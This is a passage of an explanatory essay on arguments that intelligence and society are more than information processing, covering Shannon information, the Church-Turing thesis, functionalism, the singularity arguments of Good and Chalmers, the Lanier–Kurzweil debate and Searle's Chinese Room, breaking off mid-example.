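# Arguments that intelligence and social systems are more than information processing, and what they mean for the technological singularity

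## What does it mean to call a mind or a society an information processor?

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation. Its supporters describe the mind as a system that takes in signals, stores and transforms them, and sends signals out, following rules that could be written down without mentioning neurons or any other material. Some writers describe societies in the same way, as systems in which people exchange messages and these exchanges produce prices, laws and shared beliefs. Since the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have objected that such descriptions leave out something essential, but they disagree about whether it is understanding, practical skill, mathematical insight, the living body, culture or something else.

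Their objections are anti-reductionist: they argue that information processing cannot fully explain or reproduce intelligence or society. This matters for the forecast of a technological singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast or too far for people to predict or control. If intelligence is only information processing, better processors and programs should eventually make machines more intelligent than any person, but if it is something else, the forecast needs a different defence.

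### Information without meaning

"Information" has an exact technical sense, which comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to know how much capacity a communication line needs. The engineer who builds the line cannot know which message someone will send, so the line must be able to carry every possible message. Shannon therefore measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits because they have 2^N joint positions. A teletype with 32 symbols carries five bits per symbol, because 2^5 is 32.

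Real messages are not all equally likely, so Shannon used the formula H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of message i. A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, since its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads gives none.

The formula does not depend on what a message is about. Shannon called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and the mathematician Warren Weaver concluded in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning can carry exactly as much information as pure nonsense. Shannon also produced text resembling English without using meaning. He chose each word only according to how often it follows the word before, and the result included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

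A physiologist who measures the traffic in a nerve in bits learns something about the nerve's capacity but nothing about what the signals mean to the animal, if they mean anything. An opponent of computationalism can accept all of Shannon's theorems. But the fact that Shannon's measure leaves out meaning doesn't show that an information processor can't deal in meaning, just as weighing an object without recording its colour doesn't show that the object has no colour.

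### What a procedure can do

The theory of computation began in the 1930s, when a "computer" was a clerk who did sums and the mathematician Alan Turing asked what such a clerk could achieve by rote. According to Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is "effective" in this sense if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity.

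Turing replaced this loose notion with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A typical instruction is to write a 0, move one square left and go to state 7 if the machine is in state 4 and reads a 1. Turing argued that the clerk's work can always be broken into steps like these, because a person can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and needs only finitely many states of mind. He also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does that machine's work. Nearly every modern computer follows this plan.

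The Church-Turing thesis, named partly after the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can do whatever an effective method can do. Logicians accept it, partly because several quite different definitions of an effective method turned out to cover the same mathematical functions. But no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop. There are also more functions on the whole numbers than there are programs, so most of these functions have no program that computes them.

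People often use the same name for a much stronger claim. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. In Copeland's careful version, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. This claim is about physical systems such as brains and storms, rather than what a clerk can calculate. Its truth depends on the laws of physics, and Copeland treats it as an open question. For instance, in 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions and obeys the ordinary wave equation, yet behaves in a way that no Turing machine can reproduce. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

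A more familiar case is a record of radioactive decay, with a 1 for every second in which some atom in a sample decays and a 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random and the record runs forever, with probability one no Turing machine could print it. Yet nobody can use such a record to solve a problem chosen beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore separates the bold thesis, that Turing machines can match every physical process, from a modest one, which covers only devices that people could build, set and read. Every computer that engineers have built so far fits the modest thesis.

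The thesis about clerks does not imply the claim about physics, though the two are easily confused. John Searle, a philosopher critical of the computational view of mind, made this mistake in 1992 when he wrote that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the brain. Copeland uses the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the related mistake of inferring from the thesis that mental processes are computations. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes a philosopher's astonishment at finding the fallacy in an encyclopedia article printed under the philosopher's own name. Believing that the brain does something no Turing machine can do therefore doesn't contradict Church or Turing, and the opposite belief needs evidence from physics and neuroscience.

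### Simulating a thing and being one

If a computer can simulate a brain, does it have a mind? The word "simulate" covers two relations. When a universal Turing machine simulates another Turing machine, it computes the same function. When a weather model simulates a storm, it calculates numbers that roughly describe how the air moves, but it produces no rain. A simulation reproduces the form of a process, while an instantiation is a real case of it. For some processes, a simulation is also an instantiation. A simulated addition, for example, is an addition because it produces a correct sum. Much of the debate over machine understanding, including Searle's part in it, is about whether simulating thought produces real thought, as with addition, or only a description of it, as with a storm.

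It is also unclear which objects compute. On the simplest account, an object performs a computation if we can match its physical states, in order, to the steps of the computation. If a rock warms through four temperatures in the morning sun and we label them 0, 1, 0 and 1 in order, the rock has computed the sequence 0101, just like a circuit that keeps reversing its output. By this standard, almost everything computes almost anything, so it is trivially true that the mind is a computer.

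Philosophers have responded by requiring more than a matching between physical states and the steps of a computation. One common requirement is that each state causes the next. Another is that the system would still have taken the right steps if it had started in a different state. The rock fails both tests, because it is warmed by the sun rather than by its own earlier states, and in the evening the same rock at the same temperature may cool instead. Requirements like these make computationalism a claim that could be false, which both its supporters and its opponents need.

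### The same mind in different materials

The idea that thinking is calculation is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning", and in the same book he likened a commonwealth to an individual human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) includes Hobbes among the forerunners of functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of what it does. A functionalist might define pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. Some kind of nerve activity plays that role in humans, but on this definition a Martian or an android would also be in pain if something else in it played the same role.

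The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view. The rival theory then identified pain with a physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) pointed out that this theory requires a single state that occurs in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in any creature unable to feel it. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would also have to have this state. Because the theory covers every mental state, one exception would refute it, such as hunger having a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought such an exception overwhelmingly likely. But he conceded that evolution has produced almost the same eye in both animals from different cells, so it might conceivably have produced the same brain state for pain.

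Putnam combined functionalism with computationalism by treating mental states as the states of an abstract machine. A table gives the probability of each next state and each movement, given the current state and set of sensory inputs. Different hardware can run the same table, just as different computers run the same program. But functionalism doesn't require computationalism, because a functional role might belong to some process that no Turing machine can carry out. Putnam noted that even a body joined to a soul could have the right organisation. He later doubted the machine version.

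Putnam stipulated that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that each have the pain-feeling kind of organisation on their own. He added this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as one creature in pain. Without it, a functionalist has little ground for denying that a sufficiently well-organised society has a mind. Some writers welcome this result. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, treats consciousness as a "substrate-free functional property" that arises from communication, and describes society as a meta-organism made of billions of communicating minds. Fitz offers this as the motive for a research programme, not as a finding.

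A society can be called an information processor in a weak sense that doesn't imply a group mind. For example, an election turns millions of ballots into one result by a fixed rule. Anti-reductionists ask whether that rule captures everything that makes it an election, including what the voters think they are doing.

### Ability, understanding and location

People who say that "a computer could never really think" may be making any of three claims. The first, about ability, is that no computer will ever do some of the things people do, such as calm a frightened child as well as a good nurse can. The second, about understanding, is that a computer could do what people do and still not understand or experience anything. For example, a program might translate a love letter perfectly without understanding what love is. The third, about location, is that intelligence depends on bodies, cultures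 and institutions, and so cannot be gathered into one machine. On this view, a surgeon's skill lies partly in trained hands, colleagues and a working hospital.

Different evidence counts against each claim. A machine that calms the child refutes the claim about the nurse. Even an excellent machine translation doesn't refute the claim about love, because people who make that claim already accept that a machine could translate well. A machine's success at surgery settles little about the surgeon claim until we know how much the machine relied on the people and institutions around it. Writers cause confusion when they defend one of these claims with an argument for another, or when they abandon a failed prediction about ability and say their point was always about understanding.

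### The singularity and the argument for it

The idea of a singularity also has several versions. The oldest in common use comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He also expected that it would need some physical embodiment of meaning, as he believed the brain has.

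The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983 and popularized it in a 1993 essay. Vinge emphasized that once minds greater than ours exist, people can no longer foresee what happens next, and expected such minds between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, emphasized acceleration, with technology of every kind improving faster and faster. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2030. These ideas are separable, since technology could accelerate without any machine designing its successor, and the future could become unpredictable for other reasons.

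A related argument concerns speed alone. If computers double in speed every two years and human-level machines take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. Physics rules out infinite speed, but the physical limits may be far above human level.

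The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into a form that shows where one can object. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long people will build AI, unless what Chalmers called a "defeater" gets in the way.
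2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow it soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.

If all three premises hold and no defeater occurs, AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and many forecasters now expect it much sooner. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It may be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources, or a motive, as when people decide not to build such systems or forbid others to. Chalmers defined the term this narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity.

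Chalmers based the first premise mainly on the prospect of copying the workings of a brain in a computer. The second assumes that whatever method produces AI will probably allow some improvement. The third requires the strongest assumption, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains can go on forever without passing a certain limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had defined each step as an increase of at least some fixed size. That answers the mathematical objection but leaves open whether each generation of machines can build a successor better by that much, and Chalmers accepted that one may question this.

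Chalmers thought that someone could believe in the singularity without being a computationalist. He measured intelligence purely by what a system does, so a machine that understood nothing could still satisfy the premises and transform the world. He also did not require AI to be a Turing machine. If brains use some physical process that no Turing machine can follow, engineers might learn to use it too. Several commentators replied that intelligence depends on a body or a culture, and Chalmers answered that builders could give AI a robot body and other intelligent systems for company. That answer establishes that a machine could have a body and a culture, but not that engineers could supply them cheaply, or that the result would still be one machine improving itself at electronic speed.

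Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. One of their main hopes is to move a person from a brain into a computer, which makes sense only if what matters in a person is a pattern that could exist in another material. Many of them therefore assume that minds are information processes.

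## Are people and cultures nothing more than patterns of information?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that many of his colleagues had turned a useful idea into a creed. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he called the creed "cybernetic totalism". Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback, as in a thermostat, and Lanier admired it. What he objected to was treating it as a complete account of people, culture and history. He listed six beliefs:

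1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Darwin's theory of evolution, or something like it, is the best description of all creativity and culture.
5. The rapid growth in computer speed known as Moore's Law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
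6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, life and matter will become as changeable as software, and computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

To Lanier, the last belief seemed to follow from the others. He wondered whether scientists who accepted the others, such as the biologist Richard Dawkins, saw a flaw in the reasoning that let them avoid the conclusion. He suggested that the flaw might lie in the difference between the ideal computers of theory and the computers people actually build, and he asked readers to judge that point separately from his philosophical objections. Someone can agree with him about real computers and still believe people are patterns of information.

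Ray Kurzweil, one of the believers Lanier named, replied with *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He didn't accept the label, and he rejected one of the six beliefs outright.

### A useful metaphor or the only one

Lanier agreed that one can think of a person as a gene's way of copying itself, and that the idea can even be beautiful. But an accurate description can still be useless for some purposes, and he complained that his colleagues mistook a workable point of view for a superior one.

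The theory of memes applies the idea of information to culture. Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a slogan or a recipe, that passes from mind to mind by imitation. People copy memes imperfectly, and the versions that are easier to remember or more pleasant to repeat displace the rest, much as successful genes do. Lanier objected that the theory lets its supporters feel they have understood all of culture without studying any particular culture, since it treats every tradition as another arrangement of the same bits.

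Lanier's complaint that scholars who use memes avoid detailed work is about their habits, which careful scholars could change. Biologists who accept natural selection, for example, still spend years studying a single species of beetle. A harder problem is deciding what counts as a copy of a meme. A football crowd and a lone protester facing soldiers may sing the same national anthem, but nobody could tell from the words and notes alone what either was doing. A supporter of memes can reply that the singers' beliefs and intentions are information too. But then scholars have to describe those beliefs in detail, which is the work Lanier accused them of avoiding. Kurzweil's reply didn't discuss memes.

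Lanier thought that even a computer needs a culture to recognise it as one, and he doubted that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater. He made a stronger version of this argument in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, excerpted in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, where he wrote that a real bullet kills people whatever they believe, but a virtual bullet exists only if somebody recognises it as a picture of a bullet. However, by varying the Macintosh's inputs and watching its circuits, patient Martians could discover that it follows rules no heater follows. They couldn't discover that the numbers it was adding were rents, but a Martian surgeon wouldn't find a rent in a landlord's brain either, so the argument doesn't separate computers from people as cleanly as Lanier wanted.

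Lanier and Kurzweil largely agreed about subjective experience. Lanier recalled debates with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, by Lanier's account, called experience an illusion that arises because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. Kurzweil accepted that experience is real, and added that no instrument could detect it in another being unless philosophical assumptions were built into the instrument.

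Lanier therefore had no measurement to justify leaving computers outside what he called the "circle of empathy", the beings a person treats as approximate equals. He admitted that his choice ultimately rested on faith. Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle, given that computers could already imitate them in detail, and complained that Lanier, like Searle, assumed his conclusion.

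### Brittle software

Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up. He called this brittleness and thought lock-in made it worse. Once many programs and users depend on an early design, replacing it is harder than putting up with its faults. Lanier had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s, and in 2000 he was dismayed to see investors placing their hopes in Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name.

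Faster hardware hadn't fixed these problems, because the tasks had grown too. Around 1990, a program on Lanier's laptop took about an hour to index his files. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, indexing them ran overnight. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the number of items, a computer that is a billion times faster can handle only about 32,000 times as many items in the same time. If each extra item doubles the work, it can handle only about thirty more items.

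Kurzweil argued that the brain's methods can't require impossible amounts of calculation, because people think in real time even though the brain's connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits. This is a good answer to the worry that intelligence needs more speed than hardware can supply, but it doesn't explain what those methods are. Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle. He knew of no air crash caused by automatic landing software, and said nobody could claim the same for human pilots.

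Kurzweil's main remedy was "self-organizing" software, which nobody writes line by line. He worked on pattern recognition, using methods such as neural networks, which adjust the strengths of their own connections in response to examples. He argued that such methods let a system become more complex without becoming more brittle. He estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetition is removed, and that a description of the brain's connections would take up a million times as much. The genome must then contain a fairly short recipe for growing a brain, and chance and experience supply the rest.

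Later events favour Kurzweil here. Language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, learn from text instead of following rules their designers wrote, and can usually handle misspelled questions. They also write and repair programs, whereas Lanier had expected maintaining software to occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". But he was right about lock-in, because the new systems run on conventional operating systems, very often Linux.

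Lanier also argued against the hope that a learning program would one day rewrite the system underneath it. In every example he knew, the layer of a system that changes quickly can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Human history doesn't fit this rule well, because culture has changed enormously in a few thousand years while the brains underlying it have hardly changed. Kurzweil made a related point when Lanier asked why evolution had never given an animal wheels, answering that evolution had produced people, who then made wheels.

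### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress speeds up because each stage supplies more powerful methods for creating the next. The first steps of biological evolution took billions of years, the first steps of human technology took tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web took only a few years.

No single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil claims that another technology then takes over. In computing, he counted five so far (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits) and expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

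Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on when each new technology arrives. Suppose each one improves performance about a thousandfold before it levels off. With a successor every ten years, performance doubles every year on average, since ten doublings make 1,024. With one every twenty years, it doubles every two years. If each successor takes longer to arrive than the last, growth is no longer exponential. Kurzweil thought inventors would keep finding replacements in time because the pressure to find one rises as the old technology nears its limits. Five past successes give his view some support, but pressure can't guarantee that a replacement exists.

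Lanier had already questioned such curves in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He wrote that dinosaurs probably grew at an accelerating rate but still didn't become as large as the universe. He also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit the curve. A pessimist could do the same with space exploration, starting at Sputnik and ending with the latest failed Mars missions, to "prove" that it was winding down.

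Kurzweil replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, but cheaper computing always helps its users, and that his graphs became clearer as he added more machines. This reply is persuasive for computing. Lanier had also seen him present a graph that ran from the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal first appeared, to modern technology. The reply is less persuasive for that graph, because someone had to choose which events from half a billion years to include.

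Lanier's best example was a 1966 prediction in *Time* magazine that by 2000 no American would need to work for a living, because automation would fund a comfortable stipend for everyone. Technology and productivity did keep growing exponentially, by most accounts, but Americans kept working. Lanier suggested several reasons, including the unequal distribution of wealth and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. Kurzweil answered that one magazine's mistake doesn't discredit every discussion of trends. That is true, but *Time* predicted the trend correctly and misjudged what society would do with the gains.

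### Thirty years of doubling

Lanier also distinguished quantity from quality. Computers were getting bigger and faster, but he saw no reason to conclude that computer science was improving at the same rate. In his reply, Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, and the computing power that a dollar buys about every year. At those rates, software productivity would grow 32-fold in thirty years, while computing power per dollar would grow about a billion-fold. Software productivity would need 180 years to grow that much.

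He based the six-year figure on his own experience. Three or four of his developers could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few" means three, the work had shrunk from 144 person-months to about ten, a fourteenfold gain. Doubling every six years would give an eighteenfold gain over the same period.

His figure for hardware may be too high as a long-run rate. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says computing power grew 20 quadrillion times in eighty years, which is one doubling every eighteen months. At that pace, computing power grows a millionfold in thirty years, as Lanier himself expected in 2000.

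On either figure, programmers improve far more slowly than their machines, so Kurzweil conceded much of Lanier's premise. This would be a serious obstacle to a singularity if people had to write intelligent software by hand, but another of Kurzweil's examples suggests that they don't. In 1985 a speech recognition program cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words, and in 2001 one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. The number of words per dollar had risen 10,000-fold in sixteen years, while doubling every six years would have produced about a sixfold gain. A larger market explains part of the fall in price, but faster computers also made it practical to train programs on far more recorded speech. The greater quantity of computing thus improved the quality of the software. Language models have since improved in the same way, with much more text and computing power. Lanier's distinction still applies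 wherever nobody has found a method that can use the extra power.

### How the dates turned out

Lanier said believers expected a break in 2020, but it did not happen. Kurzweil had already rejected that date in 2001. He forecast hardware able to match a human brain for $1,000 by 2020, the software for it around 2030, and a singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. The hardware forecast is hard to check because, as Lanier said at the time, nobody knew enough to measure brains against computers.

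Kurzweil made a more testable forecast about the brain. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years, by 2031. His main example was Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recogniser that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise. Five years before the deadline, neuroscientists are still far from having such models for the whole brain, and whole brain emulation remains a hope.

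Capable AI arrived sooner and by another route, using neural networks that borrow a general idea from the brain but don't copy the brain region by region. Kurzweil had said that copying the brain wasn't the only way to build AI, so the slow pace of brain modelling counts more against his account of how AI would arrive than against his date for it.

Kurzweil's wider record is disputed. He graded 108 predictions from his 1999 book himself and marked 89 "entirely correct", but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes the scoring of his forecasts as difficult and contentious. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he still expects an AI that can do everything any human can by 2029, and the singularity by 2045.

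### What the belief does to people

Lanier worried less about when the singularity would come than about the effect of believing in it. He argued that people who treat technology as autonomous give up responsibility for what they do with it. In Turing's test for machine intelligence, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that a computer can pass either because it has become more intelligent or because the judge has become less so. He thought the second was already happening, and gave the example of Americans borrowing money they didn't need in order to raise credit ratings set by crude programs.

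By *The Myth Of AI* (2014), this had become an argument about money. Lanier said researchers had tried and failed for three decades to write a compact program that could translate between languages. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got translation to work by matching new sentences, phrase by phrase, against an enormous collection of human translations. The collection needs fresh examples every day, because slang and current events change. Yet companies present the service as a freestanding intelligence and don't pay the translators whose work it uses. Lanier compared this to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it serves an elite.

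None of this rules out a singularity, since a harmful belief can still be true. Disbelief would also be harmful if machines did escape control. Lanier partly concedes this. He told UnHerd in 2023 that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves, but that treating AI as an alien intelligence leaves them with fewer choices.

His claim about the hidden contributors accurately describes machine translation in 2014, but it is weaker as a claim about the limits of machines. A physics student also learns from other people's books, and may later correct them. A program can also learn chess by playing only against itself, without using any human games.

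Lanier, who now works at Microsoft, still denies that there is any new entity in the machine. In The Gray Area's *Will AI become God?* (2025), he argued that technology makes sense only when it is made for someone, and that engineers lose sight of this when they call the technology itself a someone. In 2000 he called the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake, but in an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he called the technology useful and described it as "a collaboration of humans". He was surprised that statistics about word order could achieve so much, and suggested that there is more to natural language than people had realised.

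Kurzweil has moved closer to the belief that people are patterns. In a passage of his 2024 book that The New Republic quotes, he writes that consciousness probably comes from how the brain arranges information, and that what the brain is made of doesn't matter. He compares this to a picture file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive. Lanier's virtual bullet is a fair reply to that comparison, because a file looks like something only when a person views it on a screen.

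Even so, the two now describe AI in similar terms. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil said that language in machines "did not come from Mars" and that people had made it to expand who they are. He sees this as a reason for people to merge with their machines, while Lanier thinks it is a reason to credit and pay the people whose work the machines contain.

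## Can a machine understand by manipulating symbols?

In 1980 John Searle argued that everything a computer does has meaning only to the people who interpret it, just as a picture file is a picture only to a person who looks at it. His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories using "scripts", stored outlines of what usually happens in a situation such as a restaurant meal. Some AI researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories, a view Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers to study thought as meteorologists use them to study weather.

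### Inside the Chinese Room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside are sending him a story and questions about it, and he is sending back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either. His argument doesn't depend on how Schank's program worked, so he applied the conclusion to every program.

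The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out the formal version that Searle published in 1990. It has three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They say what to do with symbols by their shape, or "syntax".
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, and this is its "semantics".
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.

It follows that no program by itself amounts to a mind or guarantees one. Searle then added a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and concluded that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. An artificial brain would need those powers and couldn't get them just by running a program.

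Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the story of the room is meant to support. The conclusion applies only to programs, and a running computer is also a physical object with causal powers of its own. Searle accepted this. He thought that brains are machines and that other machines might think, provided that something besides the program made them do so.

Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this later version. Someone could hold that a program understands Chinese without experiencing anything, or that a robot has a dog's feelings without understanding any language.

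### Three replies

Searle presented the story to AI researchers before publishing it, and he printed their objections with his answers. According to the "systems reply", the man in the room is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the notes, and this system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle found it absurd that the man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone couldn't. He also imagined the man memorizing the rules and doing all the work in his head. Searle argued that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so nothing in the system would understand it either.

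That last step is weak. A computer can run a second operating system inside its own, and the inner one can freeze while the outer one works normally. Similarly, a process inside a man could have a property that the man lacks. If we ask the man in English what the story was about, he can't tell us, but if we ask in Chinese, the correct answer comes out. Searle therefore can't settle the matter by asking the man, though this doesn't prove that the memorized system understands.

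According to the "robot reply", the character for "hamburger" means nothing to the man in the room because he has no way to connect it with hamburgers, and putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs would solve this. Searle responded by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the characters now come from the camera and some of those the man sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Searle added that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols, because they have added causal connections with the outside world.

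In the "brain simulator reply", the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the machine doesn't understand Chinese, it seems the speaker doesn't either. Searle answered by imagining that the man operates a network of water pipes, with one valve for each connection between neurons. The man opens and closes valves following the rules, and the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firing and leave out whatever the brain does to produce meaning.

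The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought Searle's Chinese room misleading because a brain has no single worker who does everything. They proposed a crowd in which each person does one small part and nobody could expect to understand the conversation. Searle answered that a gymnasium full of such people wouldn't understand Chinese either. The Soviet science fiction writer Anatoly Mickevich had imagined something similar in a 1961 story. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

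The philosopher David Cole used a thought experiment to show that Searle's reaction to the pipes and the gymnasium, which many people share, may be unreliable. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons would find it just as implausible that the chemicals they release add up to a person who understands English, even though Cole does understand it.

### The quarrel of 1999

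In April 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's forecasts under the title "I Married a Computer", and in May the New York Review of Books printed Kurzweil's protest and Searle's answer. Kurzweil repeated the systems reply: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." In this reply, the man in the room is like one neuron, or like a computer's central processor, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand.

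Searle replied that Kurzweil had missed the point, because the man can't get from the symbols to what they mean, and neither can the whole computer. But the same could be said of a brain, since no neuron can get from electrical pulses to what they mean. Searle answered that we already know brains produce understanding, so they must have some power to do it. That is reasonable, but it relies on what we know about brains rather than on the thought experiment, and it doesn't settle whether the power comes from the brain's chemistry or its organization.

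Kurzweil also proposed a third possibility besides simulating a brain and duplicating one, which he called "functionally equivalent re-creation". He argued that a well-designed artificial stomach can digest a pizza, although a simulated stomach can't. Searle called the phrase ambiguous, because his pocket calculator was functionally equivalent to him at producing sums, and even better at it, but didn't go through the conscious thoughts that he did. The stomach example fits Searle's argument, because an artificial stomach works only if it contains acid or something that does the same job. Searle had no objection to an artificial brain that used "some chemistry different from neurons", as long as it had the brain's power to cause consciousness.

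The roboticist Hans Moravec also defended Kurzweil, in *Letter from Hans Moravec* (Moravec, 1999). He estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. A ten-second answer would take half a million years and billions of notes. Moravec argued that the understanding lies in the changing pattern of symbols on those notes. Searle had said in his own defence that he never thought anyone could do the work, and that more steps of the same kind wouldn't add meaning. The numbers still matter because they show how little the man we imagine with a rule book resembles the process we are judging.

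Moravec went on to explain how a pattern could have a mind for itself as well as for onlookers. One of the abilities we attribute to people is the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings. A machine with that ability could attribute them to itself, whatever anybody else thought of it. For Moravec's argument to work, the machine must use this self-description to guide what it does, because one line of code is enough to print "I am in pain". Searle would still ask why using the description should feel like anything.

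### What is a clock computing?

Moravec remarked that the same pattern in a computer's memory may stand for a number one day and a piece of sound the next. He thought this showed how natural it is to find meaning in patterns. Searle thought it showed that the meaning comes from the people who use the machine. He had already complained in 1980 that a person could treat the stomach as an information processor by calling food its input. By the early 1990s he had developed this complaint into a more radical argument than the Chinese Room. The Chinese Room grants that computers compute but denies that computing is enough for understanding. The new argument was that nothing computes at all except relative to someone who interprets it that way. Searle suggested that the molecules in a large enough wall must, under some interpretation, be running the word processor WordStar. If he was right, nobody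 could discover that the brain is a computer, because whether something is a computer depends on how people interpret it.

A drinks machine makes the problem concrete. Suppose it releases a can for every third coin. Its program has three states: A when it has taken no coins since the last can, B when it has taken one, and C when it has taken two. A coin moves the program from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A, and when no coin comes the state stays the same. One afternoon, with at most one coin an hour, the program runs like this while a clock ticks on the wall nearby:

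| Clock reads | Coin in the hour before? | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | (start) | A |
| 1 | yes | B |
| 2 | yes | C |
| 3 | no | C |
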